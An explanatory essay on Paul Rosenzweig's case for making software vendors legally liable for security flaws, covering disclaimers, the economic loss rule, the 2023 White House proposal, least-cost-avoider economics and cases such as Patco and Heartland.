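# Paul Rosenzweig on legal liability for insecure software

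## Liability for insecure software and the 2023 proposal

Software liability is a legal duty on those who make or sell software to compensate people harmed by its security flaws. When flawed software lets an intruder into a computer system, the loss could fall on the vendor, which makes and sells the software, or on the operator, which installs, configures and runs it, such as a bank or a pipeline company. It could also fall on the operator's customers and others who depend on its services. In the United States, vendors have hardly ever paid. Paul Rosenzweig, a lawyer and former homeland security official, has argued since at least 2012 that the law should change, and in March 2023 the Biden administration proposed legislation to change it.

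In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, Micah Musser (2025) defines a bug as any error that makes a program behave in a way nobody expected or wanted. A vulnerability is a bug that a malicious person could use to expose, alter or block access to data, and it does no harm until someone does so. Virtually all current American proposals attach liability only to vulnerabilities. Musser illustrates the odd result with two incidents that each cost about $10 billion. In 2017, hackers backed by the Russian state hid the NotPetya malware in accounting software from a Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. In 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that shut down their machines. Because nobody hacked CrowdStrike, most proposals would allow a suit only against Linkos, even though Linkos almost certainly could not have stopped its attackers and commentators largely agree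 that CrowdStrike cut corners.

### Why the user usually pays

Rosenzweig summarised the law in a June 2023 debate with Jamil Jaffer, who directs the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school. In the transcript, published by the Federalist Society as *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem* (2023), he describes "in practice no liability at all" for software products and services. He attributes this to licence contracts, which users accept by clicking through them during installation or by opening the box the software comes in. The licence contains a disclaimer, a term by which the vendor refuses responsibility for losses its software causes, so the buyer takes the product as is.

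In the 1980s some commentators expected courts to refuse to enforce these terms, based on the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model laws that every state has adopted at least in part. The New Republic's *We Need Strict Laws If We Want More Secure Software* reports that courts enforced them instead. The Code presumes that buyer and seller have roughly equal bargaining power, and from about the mid-1990s judges accepted that presumption even for mass-market licences that no customer can negotiate. Musser finds that courts still routinely enforce the disclaimers, with little scrutiny of whether they are too unfair to enforce. Musser also remarks that very few vendors are foolish enough to promise security expressly, though one that did would be liable for breaking the promise.

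The other legal barrier is the economic loss rule, which often bars negligence claims by people who have lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. When the parties are strangers, judges defend the rule as a way to prevent unlimited liability, since one oversight can cause losses throughout an economy and bankrupt whoever made it. When the parties have a contract, judges say they should allocate the risk in that contract. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), saying that a buyer can accept a narrower warranty in return for a lower price.

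Software victims do badly under the economic loss rule. Courts have let claims go forward over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that stalled a truck in an intersection, but most freestanding software cannot physically hurt anyone. Its failures cause financial losses, such as ransom payments, halted business and the cost of cleaning up after a data breach. In 2000, a Texas court held that the rule precluded negligence claims by Hou-Tex, an oil and gas company that had sued a software firm for failing to disclose and fix a bug. The rule varies by state, however. In a 2014 case over a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court in Minnesota examined the rule in eleven states and concluded that in six of them it did not on its face bar the claims.

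Rosenzweig and Musser disagree about which of the two barriers matters more. Rosenzweig told the debate's moderator that the obstacle was "almost exclusively contractual in nature", while Musser treats the economic loss rule as the primary barrier and disclaimers as an extra layer of protection. Musser's ranking seems better, because a disclaimer binds only whoever accepted the licence. If a thief gets into a bank's database through insecure software, the bank's customers have disclaimed nothing, because only the bank agreed to the vendor's terms. The economic loss rule still obstructs their claims against the vendor. If Congress only struck out disclaimers, the bank might recover for breach of warranty, but its customers would be no better off. Advocates of liability typically ask Congress to curtail the economic loss rule as well.

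A plaintiff who got past both barriers would still have to prove that a particular flaw caused the loss. An intruder's actions also contribute to the loss, and The New Republic's article criticizes courts for tending to treat the hacker as solely responsible. The operator may have contributed too, by failing to install a patch the vendor had issued. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, DFRLab's review of 123 writings on the subject, questions whether a vendor should be as liable for a break-in by a foreign government as for one by ordinary criminals. Plaintiffs also need adequate technical evidence. In a 2012 South Carolina case, the plaintiffs blamed a baby monitor's software for an alarm that failed before a child died. The economic loss rule did not bar their claim because the harm was physical, but they lost because their expert testimony on the computer science was inadequate.

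Public agencies fill a little of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission have both pursued companies after security failures, but those cases do not compensate the people who lost money.

### Negligence, strict liability and products liability

A law that made vendors liable for insecure software would need to specify when they are liable. Suppose a hospital connects a drug infusion pump to its network, a flaw in the pump's software lets an intruder change the dose, and the overdose injures a patient. Because the injury is physical, the economic loss rule does not apply.

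Negligence is failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, and a negligent person is liable for the harm that results. The patient must show that the vendor owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused her injury. She has a good claim if the vendor skipped a routine test that would have caught the flaw, but if it ran every sensible test and missed a flaw that nobody then knew how to look for, she has no claim and bears the loss herself. The standard of care is the level of precaution a defendant must have taken to avoid liability.

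Under strict liability, the vendor's care does not affect whether it is liable. The patient wins if she proves that the pump was defective and that the defect injured her, even if the vendor ran its tests.

Products liability is the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. A claim can rest on negligence or on strict liability. Its great advantage for the patient is that she can sue even if she did not buy the pump herself. Car makers once escaped suits because they sold to dealers, not drivers. In 1916 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, rejected that defence and held Buick responsible for a faulty wheel made by another firm. In *Cybersecurity’s Third Rail*, Jim Dempsey (2023) says today's software industry is about where the car industry was before that ruling.

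Strict liability and negligence can differ less when the complaint is about design. DFRLab notes that a judge applying strict liability would ask whether the vendor chose a foreseeably risky design, so the vendor's decisions would again matter to the case.

A hospital pump is plainly a product, but it is less clear whether a billing system with the same flawed code is one. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and The Record's *The struggle for software liability* reports that Congress would probably have to classify it as one before products liability suits could go ahead. DFRLab found that writers had argued over negligence and products liability for years with little sign of agreement. Rosenzweig favors negligence. He would hold software companies to the "reasonable man" standard that, he told Jaffer, already applies to nearly every other American business.

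### Rosenzweig's background

Rosenzweig was deputy assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security from 2005 to 2009, according to the R Street Institute (2017). He founded Red Branch Consulting, a small homeland security and cybersecurity consultancy, and lectures in law at George Washington University. American University's *Paul Rosenzweig* also lists him as a contributing editor of Lawfare, an online publication on national security law. He became a senior fellow at R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, on 20 November 2017 and left in late 2021, according to InfluenceWatch. On his first day there, in *A Brief Personal Note*, Rosenzweig (2017) quoted with approval the institute's view that externalities are "real concerns that governments must sometimes address". His economic case for software liability starts from an externality, which is a cost or benefit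 of a transaction that falls on someone outside it.

### Strategic Objective 3.3

In March 2020, three years before the 2023 proposal, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and outside experts that Congress had set up the year before, recommended a law making "final goods assemblers" of software, hardware and firmware liable for incidents that exploit "known and unpatched vulnerabilities". The duty would last "for as long as they support a product or service", according to the wording quoted in Nextgov's *The Liability Plan to Hold Software Producers Accountable for Cybersecurity* (2020). Under those terms, a vendor would not be liable for a flaw that nobody had yet discovered. According to Musser's *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (2025), the commission's draft bill allowed recovery of economic damages above $75,000 and capped liability at 15 percent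 of the developer's annual revenue. Four years after the recommendation, the commission's successor body, CSC 2.0 (2024), still called the government's work on a liability framework nascent.

The Biden administration published its version on 2 March 2023 in the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). The proposal takes up about a page, as Strategic Objective 3.3 under the third of the strategy's five "pillars", on shaping market forces. The White House wrote that markets impose too little cost on companies that introduce vulnerable products, and often reward them. It said too many vendors ship software with insecure default settings or known vulnerabilities and build in third-party code of unknown origin. It added that vendors can use their market position to disclaim all liability, which gives them less reason to test products before release.

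The administration wanted legislation that would prevent manufacturers and publishers "with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract". Small vendors could apparently still disclaim all liability, and dominant ones might still disclaim some. The White House did not define market power or say how much liability had to remain. The legislation would also set "higher standards of care for software in specific high-risk scenarios", but the White House left those scenarios to be defined later.

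The 2023 proposal also included a promise to develop an "adaptable safe harbor framework". A safe harbor shields a company from liability if it followed specified practices. The practices would come from sources such as the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which is guidance on secure coding from NIST, the US standards institute. The list would have to change as the tools for writing and checking software changed. Rosenzweig considers such a framework the hardest part of any liability system to build.

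Objective 3.3 does not use the word negligence, but it reads like a negligence rule. Liability would fall on companies that "fail to take reasonable precautions", and the White House conceded that even the most advanced security programmes cannot prevent every vulnerability. Under strict liability, a company could be liable even if it had taken reasonable precautions. Dempsey also read the proposal, on the day of its release, as demanding reasonable rather than perfect security.

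The White House's 2023 proposal would place responsibility on those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes", which is close to the economic principle Rosenzweig argues from. It would exempt end users and "the open-source developer of a component that is integrated into a commercial product". Open-source software is code that its developers publish for anyone to use free of charge, and the exemption protects volunteers whose code is included in a product that a vendor sells. It leaves unclear whether someone who publishes a complete open-source program that people run directly would be liable.

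The administration could not impose this liability by itself. It committed to working with Congress and the private sector on a bill. Rosenzweig agreed in the debate that executive action would not be enough, though he wondered whether judges might impose liability without Congress. Musser reports that by late 2025 the Trump administration had shown no particular interest in the subject.

### Regulation in the first pillar, liability in the third

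In the strategy's first pillar, on critical infrastructure, the White House chose regulation. It argued that voluntary measures had brought real improvements but that the lack of mandatory requirements had left security "inadequate and inconsistent". Federal agencies would therefore set minimum requirements for operators, using their existing powers and asking Congress to fill the gaps. The Transportation Security Administration had already issued requirements for pipelines, aviation and rail, and the Environmental Protection Agency had done so for water systems.

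A pipeline company under the first pillar has to meet its regulator's requirements even if no one attacks it, whereas a vendor under Objective 3.3 would pay after an attack if its carelessness had let the attacker do harm. Objective 3.3 lists critical infrastructure providers among those to whom software makers owe a duty of care, so the pipeline company could also be a plaintiff against a vendor.

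The White House offered the first and third pillars as parts of one plan. Rosenzweig treats them as rivals, and said in the debate that he favoured the third as "a far superior alternative to the regulatory structures offered in the first pillar". In preferring it, he assumes that injured parties would enforce it in court. Objective 3.3 uses "duty of care", a term from private lawsuits, but does not specify who could bring a claim. DFRLab points out that liability for insecure software can equally mean an agency writing standards and penalising companies that miss them. In late 2024 Nick Leiserson, an official in the White House office developing the proposal, told The Record that legal experts had urged the administration to use lawsuits, but that it was considering "a more regulatory approach", at least for setting the standard of care.

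## Why vendors should pay: the least-cost-avoider argument

Almost ten years before the White House proposed shifting liability onto vendors, Rosenzweig (2013), in *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, gave an economic argument for doing it. Lawfare published the post on 5 November 2013, the day after it collected the five parts of Jane Chong's *Bad Code* (2013), a series arguing that vendors ship careless code because the law lets them leave the cost with users. Rosenzweig thought Chong had in essence shown that vendors are the least-cost avoiders, meaning the parties that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. His reasoning has five steps:

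1. Insecurity is an externality. The price of software does not include the losses that an intrusion will cause, so vendors spend too little on preventing intrusions.
2. If bargaining cost nothing, it would not matter where the law put those losses, because the parties would strike a deal that led to the best overall result.
3. Bargaining over software is far from free. Users accept whatever licence comes with the product, know less about the code than the vendor does, and cannot easily organise.
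4. The law should therefore estimate who the least-cost avoider is and make that party liable.
5. For software, that party is probably whoever wrote the code, and perhaps the internet provider too, but not the end user.

The term "externality" does not cover all the losses Rosenzweig needs it to cover. He complains that end users bear the whole cost of security failures, but a company that buys insecure software and loses its own files is a party to the sale, so its loss is not external. Its problem is that it could not judge the software or negotiate better terms. The losses of that company's customers are external, as are those of strangers whom intruders attack through its machines.

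Chong's example of harm to strangers is the botnet, a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. The owners barely notice the infection, because the malware uses their machines to attack other people. Chong cites an estimate that 10 percent of American computers were infected this way. Their owners have little reason to pay extra for secure software, so vendors have little reason to offer it.

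Even users who suffer the losses are badly placed to demand better code. In a 2012 Skype-commissioned survey of some 350,000 people, 40 percent of adults did not update their software when prompted, and about a quarter skipped updates because they did not see the benefit. Chong also argues that competition fails to reward security because flaws tend to stay hidden until a product has become the standard.

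The security expert Daniel Geer drew the opposite conclusion and thought that leaving responsibility with users was the least bad option. If internet providers were responsible, Geer argued, they would have to inspect everyone's traffic closely, and if vendors were responsible, the country would need a Food and Drug Administration for software. Chong answers that the parties can share the burden. For instance, a provider could have a narrow duty to respond to highly unusual traffic. Rosenzweig thought providers could stop malware more easily than users could, but believed that legal restrictions discouraged them from trying. He said it would be deeply unjust to make providers liable without first giving them the authority to act.

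### Coase, Calabresi and the railroad

Rosenzweig explains the theory with a railroad whose engines throw sparks into a hayfield. Fitting the engines with spark arrestors costs $100,000. The farmer can avoid the fires by leaving the land beside the track unplanted, which costs $5,000 a year in lost hay. With only one farmer, nobody buys the arrestors, whoever is liable. A liable railroad would rather pay the farmer $5,000 a year, and a farmer who has to bear the loss would rather give up the hay.

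Now suppose there are 30 farmers, who lose $150,000 between them. If the railroad were liable, it would now buy the arrestors. If it were not, the farmers could pay the $100,000 for them and still be $50,000 better off. But they would all have to agree on their shares, and each would do best by letting the others pay. If they fail to agree, the railroad will get arrestors only if it is liable. Software users are in the same position as the farmers, except that there are millions of them.

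Rosenzweig mistakenly puts the tipping point at 100 farmers. It should be 20, which is $100,000 divided by $5,000. The figure of 100 fits the cost of $1,000 per farmer that he used earlier in the post. He also compares a yearly loss with a one-off installation cost. If the arrestors lasted ten years, two farmers would be enough, ignoring interest. These errors don't undermine the principle, but they show that small changes to the numbers can change the answer a lot.

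The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that the legal rule would not matter if bargaining were free. Medema (2014), in *Juris Prudence*, gives a typical version, in which parties with well-defined property rights and no transaction costs will bargain to the same efficient outcome whoever held the rights at the start. Rosenzweig also credits Coase with the least-cost-avoider rule, both in the post and in the 2023 debate, but that rule comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Medema finds its basis in a 1961 article and cites Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for the rule itself. The Federalist Society's short teaching video, *Best Cost Avoider*, also credits the book.

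The attribution matters because Coase used the same railway example to warn against assuming that whoever causes the damage should pay for it. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) took the example from the economist Arthur Pigou, who apparently thought railways should compensate the owners of woods that their sparks burned. Coase imagined a railway running two trains a day. Each year they provide services worth $250, cost $100 to run and burn $120 of crops, leaving a gain of $30. If the railway has to pay for the crops, farmers get the market price whether or not their crops burn, so they plant more land beside the track. If the damage then doubles, the railway loses money running two trains. It also loses money running one, which provides $150 of services, costs $50 to run and burns $120 of crops, so it closes.

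An operator that expected full compensation might also be less careful with its patches and passwords. A negligence rule reduces this problem because an operator that might recover nothing still has a reason to protect itself.

Calabresi's version also helps identify whom liability should protect. He thought about large classes of people, such as drivers and pedestrians, who have no contract with one another and could never gather to make one. In 1961 he accepted that between commercial buyers and sellers it might make no difference who bears a loss at first, because the price can adjust. On that view, the argument for liability is fairly weak for a large bank that can negotiate the terms of the software it buys, but much stronger for the bank's customers.

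### What better code costs and what it saves

Rosenzweig acknowledges that who the least-cost avoider is depends on the facts. His main evidence is a single comparison. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had recently estimated that cybercrime and espionage cost the American economy $100 billion a year and more than 500,000 jobs, and he suspects that fixing the code would cost less.

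This is the wrong comparison, because better code would prevent only some of those losses. A thief with a stolen password does not need a flaw in the software. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that better code would cost vendors $40 billion a year and prevent 30 percent of the losses. The cost would be well below $100 billion, but the country would be spending $40 billion to save $30 billion. At that cost, the code would have to prevent more than 40 percent of the losses to be worthwhile.

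Even then, vendors might not be the right party to hold liable. Suppose spending that $40 billion on better code would save $60 billion, but operators could save the same $60 billion by spending $25 billion on faster patching. The operators would then be the least-cost avoiders.

The actual calculation would need further adjustments. Rosenzweig notes that some protections, such as firewalls, divert attackers to less protected targets, so part of what one company saves is another company's loss. Other measures make everyone on the network a little safer. He also says the cost of better code should include useful software that arrives late or never. He thinks this cost might be significant, though well-designed liability rules could limit it, and he invites contrary evidence. "In the end, we don't know the answer to this question," he writes.

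Chong gives some reasons to think vendors could improve security cheaply. The security company Qualys found from 40 million scans that 10 percent of vulnerabilities accounted for 90 percent of exposure, so a vendor might remove much of the risk without fixing everything. Chong calls the buffer overflow, one of the most common serious flaws, "entirely preventable". It occurs when a program writes more data into a piece of memory than the memory can hold, which can let an attacker take control. Makers of software for commercial aircraft already have to meet a strict safety standard, which suggests that the industry can be careful when it has to be. But this evidence doesn't show how much better code would cost for ordinary products, and aviation software may be expensive because it has to meet that standard.

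Chong agrees with opponents of liability that nobody can write flawless software of any size, but thinks this is irrelevant, and compares two cases against General Motors. In *Evans*, a federal appeals court rejected a claim over a station wagon's weak side protection, saying a manufacturer need not make a car "accident-proof or foolproof". Two years later, in *Larsen*, another appeals court asked whether the company could have designed a car that made accidents less harmful, a question a court could also ask about software.

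### Whether the market has failed

In the Federalist Society's debate, Jaffer disputed the argument's first step, saying that nobody had demonstrated a market failure. He argued that if the country has less security than the White House would like, that may only mean the market is working and buyers do not want to pay for more. He cited the constant updates to his phone and computer, and the cybersecurity industry, in which he has worked and invested.

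Rosenzweig replied that people on a network buy the protection useful to them, but not the extra protection that would benefit everyone downstream. He added that ransomware attacks were rising, though he conceded that the field lacks good metrics.

The rise in attacks is weak evidence, since attackers may have improved or found more to steal. Rosenzweig's point about people downstream is better. A thriving security industry shows that companies will pay to protect themselves, which he never denied. Jaffer later conceded that the market did not work perfectly because companies lacked information about threats. He wanted the government to share more classified intelligence with them and to try incentives before liability.

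The claim that vendors escape the cost of their flaws still has academic support. Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025) argue in *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* that because consumers bear most of the harm, vendors have every incentive to rush out poor products and no incentive to improve quality control. Saying they have no incentive to improve seems too strong, since Rosenzweig himself said in the debate that vendors were doing a better job than they had ten years earlier.

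### Old flaws and missing patches

To show that vendors were still doing too little, Rosenzweig read out the years of the vulnerabilities on a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of the "top ten" most exploited. He gave eleven dates, ranging from 2017 to 2020, and said that all the flaws were more than three years old and unpatched.

He appears to have used an out-of-date list. The years nearly match those in CISA's *Top Routinely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021), which covers the flaws attackers used most in 2020. A list for 2020 cannot include a flaw discovered in 2022, so it could not show how old the most exploited flaws were in June 2023. CISA also wrote that most of the top flaws in 2020 had become public within the previous two years.

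Jaffer answered that vendors had fixed these flaws, but operators had held off installing the fixes for fear of disrupting a critical system. The list supports him, since CISA said that organisations could deal with its vulnerabilities by applying available patches. Three of the top 15 flaws in the next edition, CISA's *2021 Top Routinely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, had also been routinely exploited in 2020, which the agency took as a sign that many organisations patch too slowly. Even Chong, who favours liability, reported that about 90 percent of successful exploits hit unpatched systems. Jaffer added that if liability moved to operators, they might take systems offline or avoid the latest software.

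Rosenzweig's example of the buffer overflow is a better reply. He said the industry had known about the problem for 18 years and had not fixed it because fixing it was expensive and vendors bore no responsibility for the results. Patching one such error does not stop a vendor from shipping another.

One entry on CISA's list supports both men. The equation editor in Microsoft Office had a buffer overflow. It dated from November 2000, and Microsoft shipped it in every supported version of Office without rebuilding it. Microsoft had about 17 years to catch the error before the flaw was catalogued in 2017. Four years later, attackers were still exploiting it on machines whose owners had not installed the fix.

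More recent figures limit Jaffer's objection. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA 2024), attackers first exploited 11 of the 15 top vulnerabilities of 2023 as zero-days, before the developer knew about them. The 2022 report listed only two. No operator could have installed a patch before the first attacks on these zero-days, though perhaps many later victims could have patched in time. But the figures do not show that the vendors were careless, since a careful vendor can miss a flaw.

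AI may change what counts as reasonable care in software security. Business Report's *AI is uncovering software security flaws at a record pace* (2026) says that the main US database had recorded more than 45,000 vulnerabilities by late July 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, largely because AI finds them faster. Mondaq's *Zero Day Factory* argues that wide access to such tools "may change the standard of care for software developers", and suggests that vendors run them on their own products. Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) warns companies that calling the threat new may be a weak defense after an AI-enabled breach. These tools strengthen the case that vendors are the least-cost avoiders, because they make it cheaper to check code before release. They also give operators more patches to install. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*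 imagines AI agents that patch flaws as they find them, but notes that vendors currently control the timing of patches and that giving buyers that control would raise new questions about liability.

### Innovation and the car industry

Jaffer's other main objection was that liability would crush innovation. He said it had done so in Europe, where it kept start-ups out and entrenched large companies that could absorb the cost. He thought American software had flourished partly because the government had not interfered.

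Rosenzweig agreed that slow, top-down, European-style regulation would stifle innovation, but denied that ordinary negligence liability would. He said the "reasonable man" standard had been part of the common law for 500 years and had not prevented the steam or industrial revolutions. He added that the prospect of lawsuits had not stopped Tesla from building a self-driving car. Jaffer replied that Tesla was the exception, and that American cars had otherwise stayed much the same since the early 1900s, while software had changed far more in each year since the 1980s.

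The comparison is weak evidence because cars and software differ in many ways besides their liability rules. A new car, for example, needs a factory. Jaffer's history also fits his theory poorly. As Chong recounts, courts in the 1960s were still reluctant to hold car makers liable for designs that made crashes more harmful, so car makers had little of this liability to fear for about half of the period in which Jaffer thinks car innovation stalled. Rosenzweig's examples show that some innovation survives liability, but they don't show how much would be lost, which is the question that matters.

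Chong accepts the car analogy only in part. Car defects usually threaten injury or property damage, whereas software ranges from video games to aircraft navigation systems. Chong would therefore hold software in life-critical systems and critical infrastructure to stricter standards than ordinary commercial products. That would limit the harm to innovation, because most start-ups would face the lighter duty. Chong also notes that regulators as well as courts made cars safer. In 1966 Congress gave a federal agency the power to set and enforce safety rules, so the car industry is an awkward model for Rosenzweig, who prefers lawsuits to regulation.

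### Colonial Pipeline

Rosenzweig's chief example of an externality in the debate was the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the operator of the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. In the spring of 2021, a criminal group based in Russia locked the company's files and demanded payment to unlock them. The pipeline shut down, and the East Coast ran short of gasoline. Rosenzweig said Colonial had "manifestly underinvested" in keeping its systems up to date because it was not going to pay for the four days that everyone else went without fuel.

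The Colonial Pipeline shutdown is a good example of an externality, but it does much less to show that vendors should pay. *The Cyber Social Contract* (Foreign Affairs, 2022) reports that the security firm Mandiant found the shutdown probably began with a single compromised password. An intruder with a working password may not need any flaw in a vendor's code. Drivers would probably have had no claim under the White House's 2023 proposal, which targeted software makers.

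By 2023, Rosenzweig had widened his list of least-cost avoiders. In 2013 he named software writers and internet providers, and contrasted them with end users. In the 2023 debate he said the least-cost avoider was clearly not the consumer, not necessarily the coder, and often "the third party implementer", the company that sets up and runs the software. He now treated Colonial as a company that should pay, though in 2013 it might have counted as a user in need of protection.

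Jaffer said this example proved that the proposal "really isn't about software liability" and would lead to liability for banks, hotels and even a McDonald's whose electronic system made the coffee too hot. He was right that the Colonial example supports making operators liable. But Rosenzweig was consistent, because his principle puts the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, and at Colonial that was the operator.

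The example does undermine the step from that principle to a law aimed at vendors. Calabresi applied the principle to whole classes of people, and a statute that made vendors liable as a class would not have covered Colonial. A law that made both vendors and operators liable would have covered it, but a court would then have to work out in each case which of them could have prevented the harm for less. Rosenzweig admitted in 2013 that nobody knew the answer even for the industry as a whole.

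## Lawsuits for negligence in place of regulation

If nobody knows in advance who could prevent a security failure most cheaply, courts can work it out after each failure. Rosenzweig has preferred this to regulation since at least 2012. In the Federalist Society's 2023 debate, he complained that federal regulators are slow, know less than the industries they supervise, and can impose punitive or even criminal penalties. He also complained that large companies capture them (bend them to serve the companies' interests), and he thought the courts were generally harder to capture. Because he also doubted that the market was providing enough security, he called liability his "middle way".

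Rosenzweig's preference for lawsuits goes back to a dispute over Senate cybersecurity bills, some of which would have had the federal government identify good security practices and make critical infrastructure companies follow them. *Cybersecurity and Civil Liability* argued that lawsuits would work more flexibly. His example was *Patco v. People's United Bank*, in which a bank had just agreed to repay a customer whose account hackers had robbed. The post is undated, but it mentions a Wired story that appeared "today", and that story, *Bank Agrees to Reimburse Hacking Victim $300K in Precedent-Setting Case* (Zetter, 2012), was published on 30 November. In October 2013 he added a second case in *When Companies Are Hacked, Customers Bear the Brunt. But Not for Long*, published in The New Republic, and wrote that the country seemed to stand "at the dawn of a new era of cybersecurity tort liability".

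Agencies are not always as slow as Rosenzweig suggests. Dempsey (2025) writes in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that the federal security directives for pipelines and railroads last only a year at a time, which gives the agency a regular chance to update them. Capture by industry is a real danger, but it also threatens any liability law that Congress writes. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told The Record that the White House was consulting software companies about liability so diligently that she worried about capture.

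### Patco v. People's United Bank

Patco Construction, a small builder and property developer in Sanford, Maine, paid its staff online through Ocean Bank, a division of People's United. It made these payments on Fridays, always from its own offices, and never for more than $36,634.74. According to the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a Patco employee's password and security answers to make six withdrawals over seven days in May 2009, totalling $588,851.26. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, leaving Patco with a loss of $345,444.43.

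The bank's software, which scored each payment's risk from 0 to 1,000, flagged the theft. Patco's normal payments scored between 10 and 214, and the first fraudulent one scored 790. But nobody at the bank reviewed the scores, and a high score only triggered the customer's security questions. In June 2008 the bank had lowered the payment amount that triggered those questions from $100,000 to $1, so Patco typed its answers at least once a week. A keylogger, a malicious program that records typing, could easily have captured them.

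Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers business funds transfers, a bank normally bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer. It can shift the loss to the customer if it followed an agreed security procedure that was "commercially reasonable". The district court ruled that Ocean Bank's procedure met that test. In July 2012 the First Circuit reversed, holding that the bank's failures, taken together, made the procedure unreasonable. The judges left open whether Patco had duties of its own and suggested that the parties settle. They settled that November for about $390,000, according to the law firm Mintz (2012). This covered the whole loss plus about $45,000 in interest.

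Rosenzweig's retellings differ from the opinion. In 2012 he called the settlement a judgment. In The New Republic he wrote that a manager had reviewed an alert and ignored it, that all the money went offshore, and that the district court had relied on disclaimers in the bank's contract. The opinion doesn't mention a manager's review, and the thieves did not get all the money. In 2023 he said the money had gone to Romania, which the opinion doesn't mention either, and that the case had probably ended in a sealed settlement, though he had reported the amount ten years earlier.

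His mistake about disclaimers matters most, because in the debate he used *Patco* to illustrate how contracts prevent liability. Ocean Bank's contract limited its liability to cases of gross negligence and capped it at six months of fees. But Article 4A generally doesn't let the parties change its rules by agreement, and the bank repaid everything. *Patco* therefore shows that a statute can override a disclaimer, and the White House wanted Congress to pass roughly that kind of statute for software.

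The case, Rosenzweig's first example of a court developing cybersecurity liability, has little bearing on whether software vendors should be liable. The defendant was a bank, and the software it had bought from a company called Jack Henry did detect the suspicious payments. The standard of care came from Article 4A, a statute on funds transfers. Patco also sued for negligence, but the First Circuit upheld the dismissal of that claim because Article 4A already defined each side's duties.

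The case is better evidence for his view that courts can adapt to facts. The judges saw that asking security questions for every payment, instead of only for large ones, made the answers easier to steal, especially from a customer that made payments every week. A regulator with a checklist might have approved the practice because it looks stricter.

But regulators also helped in this case. The bank had bought its system to comply with 2005 guidance from federal banking agencies, and the court cited that guidance when it described safeguards the bank could have added. The ruling was also slow, coming more than three years after the theft, about as long as Rosenzweig says the government takes to update its security frameworks.

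### Lone Star v. Heartland

In Rosenzweig's second case, the negligence claim survived, at least for a while. In 2008, hackers stole 130 million card numbers from Heartland, a payment processor, according to Orrick's *Fifth Circuit Restores Negligence Claim in Data Breach Case* (2013). Rosenzweig gave the year as 2009 and the number as more than 160 million. The banks that had issued the cards sued Heartland for the cost of replacing them and refunding fraudulent charges. A district court in Texas dismissed their negligence claim under New Jersey's economic loss rule.

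In *In Re: Heartland Payment Sys.* (2013), the Fifth Circuit reversed the trial court, noting that New Jersey had long led the way in expanding tort liability. Rosenzweig reported that the banks had a valid negligence claim, but the court held only that the economic loss rule did not bar it "at this stage". It did not decide whether Texas law should apply instead, and The Texas Lawbook reports that both sides agreed Texas's version of the rule would prevent the banks from recovering. *Heartland Says Texas Law Bars Banks' Data Breach Claims* (Siegel, 2014) reports that Heartland asked the trial court in October 2014 to dismiss the claims again under both states' rules. Heartland was also an operator, so neither of Rosenzweig's two cases involved a claim against a software vendor.

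### How car makers became liable

Rosenzweig expects courts to lead on software because they led on cars. In the transcript of the debate, he names "California v. Greenwood" as the case in which a court refused to enforce car makers' contracts because they were contracts of adhesion, meaning standard terms that a buyer cannot negotiate. But *California v. Greenwood* is a 1988 Supreme Court decision about police searching rubbish without a warrant.

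He may have meant *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), in which New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce the disclaimer in a car warranty. The name he used is closer to *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which California's highest court adopted strict liability in a case about a power tool.

Rosenzweig is right that courts acted first. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) recounts how courts introduced strict products liability in the 1960s and 1970s without waiting for legislatures. Rosenzweig adds that car makers then sought regulation rather than face lawsuits in 51 jurisdictions. But the 1966 car safety law let injured people keep suing, so manufacturers faced both regulation and lawsuits.

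### Negligence or a defective product

*Henningsen* and *Greenman* also made companies liable without proof of carelessness, which Rosenzweig doesn't usually ask for. In 2013 he described lawsuits over negligent security as a step towards "product liability for software defects". In 2023 he began with the products liability rules for cars and then defended a "reasonable man" standard. At one point he spoke of "reasonable man liability for their willful neglect", which combines two very different standards, ordinary negligence and willful neglect.

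In October 2023, Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, also a law professor at Fordham, argued in Lawfare that products liability was the better model. According to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), they argued that it gives vendors better incentives, handles complex legal issues better and helps close the gap between what the industry knows and what a court knows.

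Rosenzweig's example of the buffer overflow shows how negligence and products liability can lead to different results. Programmers who write in C or C++ have to avoid such memory errors themselves, while newer languages such as Rust largely prevent them. In a negligence case, a vendor that used C++ could answer that it trained its staff, tested the code and still missed the error. Dempsey reports that even people who favour such practices admit that no reasonable amount of effort will catch every memory error in C or C++. In a products liability case, the victim could instead argue that a safer design was readily available, a question Dempsey says juries consider every day. He notes that Google put 1.5 million lines of Rust into the 2022 version of Android without any memory-safety problems.

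But a victim could also argue in a negligence case that choosing C++ for a new product was careless. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998 the American Law Institute's influential guidance has called for judges to weigh the risk of a product's design against its utility, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Under either approach, the court would have to decide what was feasible at the time. Dempsey reported in early 2025 that researchers at Google and Apple considered rewriting their old code in a safer language impractical, but AI has since made such rewrites much cheaper.

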